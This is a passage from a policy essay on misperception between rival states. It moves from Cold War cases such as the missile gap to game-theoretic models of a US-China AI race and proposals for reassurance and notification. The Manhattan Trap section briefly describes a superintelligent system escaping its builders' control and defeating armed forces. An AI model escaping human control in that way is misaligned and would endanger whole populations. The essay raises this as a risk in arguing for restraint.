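|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sino-Soviet split was staged | Not very; allies often quarrel | Private letters between the parties showed a real quarrel | Golitsyn, whose standing rested on the theory | Wrong |
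| Nixon's renunciation was a trick | Very; states seldom give up a weapon | A double agent's false reports supported the suspicion | Soviet biologists and generals who wanted money | Wrong |
| The Sverdlovsk anthrax came from a weapons site | Very | Defectors later described the wider program | Americans who distrusted Soviet promises | Right |
| The West was preparing a nuclear attack in the early 1980s | Not very; most of the KGB's signs occur in peacetime | An East German spy at NATO saw no preparations | The KGB, and perhaps Andropov | Wrong |
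| Beijing timed R1 for the inauguration | Not very | None public | Supporters of tighter export controls | Unproved and weakly supported |
| Huawei timed its phone for Raimondo's visit | Fairly | None public | Huawei, and supporters of export controls | Unproved but plausible |
| China has one project for superhuman AI | No single event to judge | None public | American AI companies and contractors | Unproved and unlikely |
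| Washington and its AI companies jointly planned the response to Kimi K3 | Not very; officials were reacting to the same model | Leaks showed officials disagreeing over policy | Chinese officials and companies | Right about shared aims, unproved about a joint plan |

In every case somebody stood to gain from the claim, including the one where the suspicion was right. A motive for making a claim is therefore a reason to check it, but isn't enough to show whether it is true.

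The first two features are more helpful, though neither is reliable alone. Nixon's renunciation was highly unusual, but a fake renunciation would have been nearly as odd as an honest one. The pattern of victims in the anthrax deaths, by contrast, was hard to explain without a leak. Evidence from insiders settled the argument over the Sino-Soviet split for most analysts, but the double agent's reports were also inside evidence, and they were false.

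No outsider has inside evidence on the three suspicions about Beijing and Huawei, so analysts can only infer from timing and motive. China's secrecy is part of the reason, but private companies everywhere tend not to disclose how they choose launch dates.

### Cases that nobody remembers

The table is also a poor sample because cases get into the history books by being dramatic. The rate at which analysts wrongly see a plan is the number of false suspicions divided by the number of releases that had no plan behind them. If commentators wrongly suspected a government of arranging five AI releases, their error rate would be 50 percent if ten releases had no plan behind them, but 1 percent if 500 did. Famous errors give us only the five, because analysts forget the releases they looked at and judged to be ordinary.

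Missed plans have the same problem, and it may be worse. Researchers can find false suspicions in newspaper columns and memos, but they can't count plans that nobody has discovered. If Boris Yeltsin had kept up the Soviet denials and no one had defected, historians might now describe Sverdlovsk as an example of American paranoia.

Remarks about famous models are also more likely to be remembered. Other people were presumably as confident as the columnist in The Independent about models that are now forgotten. Searching for phrases such as "no coincidence" skews the sample further, because it finds only people who saw a plan.

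### A study that could settle it

A proper test would need two parts, one on real predictions and one on judgments with the names removed.

In the first part, analysts in both countries would predict when the other side will time a release for political effect. Before each quarter, they would receive a list of summits, elections, hearings and new export rules, and would estimate the probability that a major model from the other country will appear within, say, two days of each. Listing the events in advance would prevent analysts from choosing one to fit a release that had already become famous. The researchers would then compare the number of releases near those dates with the number in similar periods without a political event, allowing for holidays and trade fairs. They would also record every public claim that a government had arranged a release, and every release that drew no such claim,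 to measure how often releases draw these claims.

Someone would have to code a great deal of text, which newer tools make easier. *MDAF* (2026) presents an automated method for labeling foreign policy statements by who is acting, what attitude they take and how wide the policy is, and uses it to compare statements about China from the United States, Britain and three allies between 2017 and 2024. The same approach could label whether a writer names a company, a ministry, a national leader or nobody as the planner. People would need to check a sample by hand, because a word search like the one in the 2021 count could not distinguish a claim of coordination from a denial of one.

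In the second part, analysts would read descriptions of real clusters of releases, some Chinese and some American. The researchers would replace company and country names with neutral ones and leave out episodes as recognizable as R1. Each analyst would divide 100 percent among five explanations: chance, a shared deadline, one company reacting to another, an agreement between companies, and government instructions. Other analysts would read the same clusters labeled with a country, and half the labels would be wrong. If analysts assign a higher percentage to government instructions when the same cluster is labeled Chinese, the label caused the increase.

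This would take a fairly large sample. Suppose 20 percent of analysts suspect a government when the label is American and 30 percent do when it is Chinese. The study would need about 290 people in each group, each judging one cluster, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. The trial of Heuer's method described earlier had 50 analysts in all. Having each person judge a dozen clusters would reduce the number needed, and recruiting both Chinese and American analysts would roughly double it.

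A gap between the two labels could be justified, because Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington does, and a reader who knows this should give a Chinese government plan a somewhat higher probability. To judge whether readers raise it too much, the researchers would need cases with known answers. Lawsuits, stock market filings and interviews with former employees occasionally reveal why a company chose a date. If every cluster were uncoordinated, an analyst who always answered "competition" would get a perfect score, so the clusters should also include coordinated announcements, such as the joint statement on cryptography from OpenAI and Anthropic, or the draft export rules that two Chinese ministries published together.

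## How misreading a rival feeds a race, from the missile gap to AI

A false belief about a rival's plans does the most damage when a government spends money because of it. In the late 1950s many American officials thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground in a surprise attack. The United States expected to have only a few dozen, and people called the difference the missile gap. But in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

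### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik that October. But American analysts had expected a huge Soviet force before either event. In the JFK Library panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan says that they had forecast 500 Soviet long-range bombers by 1961. CIA economists then worked out that Soviet factories could not be making nearly that many. Analysts decided that Moscow must have switched to missiles, and forecast 500 of those instead.

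The table shows how the estimates changed. Most of the figures come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA internal history. The December 1957 figure comes from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the August 1958 figure from the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, and the August 1960 range for 1961 from *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird).

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs expected in mid-1963 |
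|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | No figure |
| August 1958 | Perhaps 500 during 1961, or 1962 at the latest | No figure |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 350 to 450 (Air Force: 640) |
| August 1960 | About 50 (Army and Navy) to about 200 (Air Force) | 200 (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA director), 700 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 (Air Force: at least 120) | 150 to 300 (Air Force: 550) |
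| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | No figure |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 |

The early estimates described what Moscow could build. Greg Thielmann explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the public then compared this possible Soviet force with the force the United States planned to build. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the intelligence agencies had started estimating what the Soviets would probably do, but the "probable" forecast for mid-1961 was still 35 to 50 times too high.

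The agencies went wrong mainly by assuming the Soviets would deploy the Sputnik rocket in large numbers. It weighed about 500,000 pounds and could not stay fueled for long, so it made a poor weapon. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. American analysts took the continuing tests as a sign of mass deployment. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces such errors to mirror-imaging, in which estimators expected the Soviet Union to make the choices America would have made.

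There were signs that the estimates of Soviet missiles were too high. In 1959 a panel of outside experts counted 15 new Soviet tests after expecting 20 to 30. They concluded that the program was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. In April 1960 a working group that had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that building a force of the expected size would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen them.

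The estimators decided that a lack of evidence did not mean a lack of missiles. This was partly reasonable, because American spy planes had not covered much of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. But finding no missiles was still some evidence, though weak, that there were none. If an analyst was 80 percent sure of a large program and the searches had an even chance of detecting one, finding nothing should have lowered the analyst's confidence to 67 percent. Instead, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies inferred mass production from the time since the first tests and the growing number of launches. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth, which suggests that the assumptions mattered more than the evidence.

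The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, consistently gave the highest figures. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, insisted in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but they had budget interests of their own, and Kaplan says people discounted their low figures for that reason. An official who ignored every estimate with a motive behind it would have rejected the most accurate ones too.

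Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles," and CIA analysts accepted this as fact that June. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles was not so important as long as the Americans believed in Soviet power. According to the historian Timothy Naftali, Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to spend less on conventional forces and more on consumers, and Soviet leaders were discussing how many floors to put on apartment buildings. Khrushchev may have known how well the bluff was working, since an American colonel with access to the intelligence estimates was spying for the Soviets. The Americans had mistaken a deliberate deception for a massive buildup.

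In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the missile gap did not exist. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, also told his CIA and British contacts that it was a hoax.

### What the error built

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, according to Bird and Bird. They think the country was ahead in ICBMs by 1961 and probably by 1959. In his September 1967 speech "Mutual Deterrence", McNamara listed 1,000 American Minuteman missile launchers, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

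It is harder to say how much of this force resulted from the missile gap. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. Kaplan says senior officials understood by about March 1961 that there was no gap, or that it favored the United States. The Kennedy administration still settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although one of Kennedy's advisers thought a few hundred would do. Naftali reports that when Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk the Soviets starting a large program and overtaking the United States four years later.

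The false estimates therefore explain the rush to start the programs better than they explain the final number of missiles. McNamara gave the error more weight, conceding in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But he had helped choose the numbers, and poor information was a more comfortable explanation than politics. In the same speech he said that American security depended on assuming a "worst plausible case." A planner who follows that rule will usually build too much even when the intelligence is good.

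In late 1961 the Kennedy administration had the deputy secretary of defense announce publicly that America was ahead. The effect on the Soviets is debatable, but Naftali argues that the announcement exposed Khrushchev's bluff and led him to put pressure on the United States around the world in 1962, ending with the missiles in Cuba. The Kennedy brothers had a private channel to Khrushchev, but nobody seems to have suggested using it to tell him America was ahead.

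The Soviet Union had 38 launchers by mid-1962 and 91 by mid-1963, and it passed the American total around 1970. Kaplan thinks the American buildup may have spurred the Soviets to match it, but notes that others think the Soviets would have done so anyway. Penkovsky's 1961 warning that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles supports the second view. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* says that, with rare exceptions, American analysts did not consider that Soviet forces might be partly a reaction to American ones, or that their own estimates could help shape the threat.

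In *Rivals, But No "Race"*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) rejected the popular doctrine that overestimates drove the arms race, arguing that it did not fit the facts. He also pointed out that the United States went on to underestimate the number of Soviet missiles and bombers for a period that "dwarfs" the three years of the missile gap. If overestimates made the United States build more, the underestimates should have made it build less. They may have done so, but the American missile force was already in place by then. An error that lasts only a few years can still matter a great deal if it comes when a government is deciding what to build.

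### A race between two governments

Whether a misreading can start a race depends on what each side wants. Suppose two governments each choose to race or hold back. The table shows what one of them gains, and the other faces the same choices.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Each government would most like both to hold back, but is worst off if it holds back alone. Hunters face the same problem when they can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

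Let p be the chance, in one government's opinion, that its rival will race. On average:

Holding back is worth 3(1 − p).

Racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p, which equals 2 − p.

Racing is the better choice once the government thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to race. At 30 percent, holding back is worth 2.1 and racing 1.7. If analysts mistake a few unrelated events for a plan and raise the estimate to 60 percent, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so the government races even though nothing about the rival has changed.

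The rival had meant to hold back, but it now sees the other side racing. It gets 0 if it holds back and 1 if it races, so it races too. Both governments end up with 1 when they could have had 3. The rival's racing doesn't show that the analysts who raised the estimate were right, though they will probably feel vindicated. A rival that had planned to race all along and one that was only responding would both be racing by now, so the likelihood ratio is one. Only evidence from before the analysts' own government started racing could show who was right.

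The rival might act before the race starts. If officials in Washington say that China is racing, an analyst in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington is about to race, and raise Beijing's own estimate of the odds past 50 percent.

In this model, a misreading matters only if it moves a government's estimate across the threshold, so many misreadings would change nothing. A government that raises its estimate from 5 to 30 percent still holds back, and one that raises it from 60 to 90 percent still races.

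The result also depends on the payoffs. Suppose that racing against a rival that holds back is worth 4 instead of 2, perhaps because the winner could dominate the loser permanently. Racing is then worth 4 − 3p and holding back 3 − 3p. Racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so correcting the misreading wouldn't change the decision. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The American missile program may have become something like it after 1961, when officials learned there was no missile gap and kept building. Beliefs about the rival also wouldn't matter to a government that thought racing to superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, because it would hold back either way.

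### Formal models of AI races

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race in which teams can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

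More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, more information about the teams' capabilities can too. With two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each chooses s = μ/(2e) = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

Now suppose both capabilities are public and one team leads by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level above Δ/e, the other team can gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake, so the leader chooses Δ/e. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 differ by one third on average, so the chance of disaster averages 67 percent. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but two teams that know they are nearly level will both take enormous risks.

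The model assumes that everyone is already racing, so it can't explain how a misreading starts a race. But it suggests that believing a race is close is dangerous whether or not the belief is true. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Ryan Fedasiuk wrote after Kimi K3 that the Chinese were only weeks behind. He may have been right, but companies might still have responded by testing their models less.

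Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a later model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a patent race. In this model, too, closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous. Spending more on safety can also increase the overall risk, because developers who feel safer release less mature systems sooner. Hatz adds that most scholars avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, since AI has many uses and is not a specific weapon.

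### The Manhattan Trap

A month after the U.S.-China commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AI, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that a race to superintelligence would defeat itself. It borrowed two assumptions from advocates of the race. One is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments are rational, care most about their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do.

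If both assumptions are true, a country that tries to build superintelligence gives its rivals a strong reason to stop it. They might sabotage or bomb its data centers and chip factories while they still can. If the project succeeds, its builders could lose control of a system able to defeat the armed forces of a superpower, and racing leaves less time to prevent that. Even if they keep control, the few people in charge could use the system to overpower the courts, the legislature and everyone else in their own country, so an American project meant to protect democracy could end it.

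Katzke and Futerman therefore think that governments would much prefer mutual restraint. In their example, the payoffs are the same as in the first game above, except that both sides get 10 if both hold back. Racing is then the better choice only if a government is more than 89 percent sure that its rival will race, so a misreading would have to be extreme to start a race. Countries could also keep an agreement without perfect verification.

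Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it races. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. They accept that the United States would then choose to race. It would hold back if it thought China was less than 10 percent likely to build superintelligence, so even a modest overestimate of China's intentions could change the decision.

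Someone who favors racing could also reply that a government faces a prisoner's dilemma if it trusts its engineers and would rather dominate than share power. Pointing to payoffs that such a government doesn't accept won't change its mind. Dan Hendrycks and his coauthor Khoja also doubt that governments can trust each other not to use superintelligence. Hendrycks and other colleagues propose deterrence instead, in which each side could sabotage the other's project. Katzke and Futerman would say that the threat of sabotage is one of the dangers of racing.

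Other researchers question the premise of a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it "not at all clear" that AI could provide one, since a country would have to be able to survive any retaliation its enemies could still carry out. If AI gives only a gradual advantage, racing is less tempting and less dangerous, and Katzke and Futerman's argument has little bearing on that case. They knew this, and set out only to show that people who believe in a decisive advantage should fear the race. It would be a mistake to use their paper as an argument against ordinary competition between AI companies.

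### Whether AI policy shows the loop

For a similar spiral to occur in AI policy, one government's mistaken belief would have to change its policy, the rival would have to react to that change, and the first government would have to take the reaction as confirmation of its belief. Each step has examples, but cases with good evidence for all three are hard to find.

The closest AI parallel to the missile gap may have started in China. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Xiao (2025), quoted by Patell and Guest, found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. That looks like overattribution, since AlphaGo was a company's research project. In July 2017 China released a national AI plan that cited other countries' AI strategies, and some Americans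 took it as a bid for supremacy. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030," the target year in the Chinese plan.

The misreading of AlphaGo probably did not cause the plan, though. China had been making industrial plans for decades, its companies were already investing in AI, and the American government really had published a strategy for AI research in 2016. AlphaGo's victories may only have made it easier for officials to get a plan approved.

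Export controls provide the best evidence that one side's policy changed the other's. China's chip program was older than the controls but, by Kyle Chan's account, became much more intense as the United States tightened them. An American official who now cites China's huge spending on chips as proof of a long-standing plan is partly right, but some of that spending is a response to American policy.

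But an American government that understood perfectly how much Chinese companies compete might still have imposed the controls to keep the best chips from a military rival. China would then have had the same reason to make its own. This is an ordinary security dilemma, and better analysis would not remove it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice." In May 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it did not become law. Supporters of the ban said that the country would otherwise lose to China. In a speech at a Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance had warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and had also warned about authoritarian governments using AI.

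Judging by the dates, fear of China often seems to have been a justification for decisions made for other reasons. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as his party had promised the previous summer. DeepSeek had released R1 less than a day earlier, and almost nobody in Washington was talking about it. David Sacks later cited R1 to defend the decision. Companies also have reasons to oppose regulation even without a rival, so a better understanding of China would take away one of their arguments without changing what they want. It could still matter to undecided legislators, particularly if they learned that China has extensive AI rules of its own.

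The United States issued an advisory on distillation in September 2026, China released draft export rules in October, and the United States issued a chip rule in November. Both governments had been preparing their restrictions for months, so neither the October draft nor the November rule can have been simply a reply to the step before it, though the sequence made it seem that way. Each government could still treat the other's announcement as a reason to go further.

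### Ways to break the loop

A government that means to hold back can try to show it with a costly signal, an action that a government planning to race would be unlikely to take. In the earlier game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a government might think there is a 60 percent chance that its rival will race. If the rival then does something that four in five restrained governments would do but only one in five racing governments would, the estimate should fall to about 27 percent, well below the threshold, and the government should hold back. If racing governments would be just as likely to do this, the estimate should stay at 60 percent.

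Patell and Guest describe how the United States might reassure its rivals about AI. It could promise publicly not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how its models behave. They also discuss steps that would make an AI attack on those countries difficult or impossible even if a later government wanted one, though some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

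These promises face two problems. A country that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, so the damage from breaking its word, which looks large today, could be trivial by then. Different people will also be in charge eventually, and power may change them. Patell and Guest accept that full reassurance would be very difficult if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. But real governments are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get it and how it would use it, so a little reassurance might be enough for a rival to decide against war.

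The restraint that Patell and Guest propose would let the United States keep building powerful AI. In the game, it would make falling behind less frightening. If holding back against a racer were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold for racing would rise from 50 to 67 percent. A government that saw a 60 percent chance that its rival would race would then hold back, even though it trusted its rival no more than before.

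Costly signals don't always work. Many Soviet officials disbelieved Nixon in 1969 even though he closed real weapons laboratories.

Governments can also exchange information. Over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why defenses against missiles would make the arms race worse. The National Security Archive's *strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused." Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting those defenses. The treaty can't be credited to that lunch alone, but the Soviets had at least heard the reasoning directly instead of guessing at it.

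Whether information calms a race depends on what it reveals. Satellites ended the missile gap by showing Americans that the Soviets were not building hundreds of missiles. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, information makes things worse by revealing how close the competitors are. Khrushchev's reaction to the American announcement of 1961 also suggests that a rival may act recklessly once it learns that everyone knows it is behind. Governments might do better to share what they intend and how they test their models than to publish exact comparisons of strength.

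They would also have to check what they were told. Katzke and Futerman think that an attempt to build superintelligence would need data centers so large that satellites could see them. But satellites can't show what the computers inside are doing, and companies now build very large data centers for ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman concede that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use fewer chips. Closer inspection could settle the question but might expose military secrets, which is one reason arms control agreements are rare.

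An agreement also has to look fair to the country that is behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Chinese officials could, without misreading anything, raise the same objection to a freeze on AI development that left American companies in the lead.

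In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis suggested a remedy that a government could adopt alone. He wrote that one would expect every government to have an office that reconstructs how its rival sees the world, and every policy paper to include a section on how others will see each option. Few governments do this. The experiments on perspective-taking are a reason not to expect too much of it, but such an office could at least have pointed out in November that the new chip rule would take effect on the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

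Talks between the United States and China about AI have had modest results. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably easy to promise, since neither side seems to have wanted AI to make that decision, and neither can check whether the other is keeping the promise. As of late 2026, no public agreement lets either country inspect the other's data centers.

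A smaller step would be for Washington and Beijing to notify each other before new export rules or government tests of powerful models. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give advance notice of their long-range missile launches, so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack. Such notice would not stop either side from racing, but analysts would have fewer surprises to explain.
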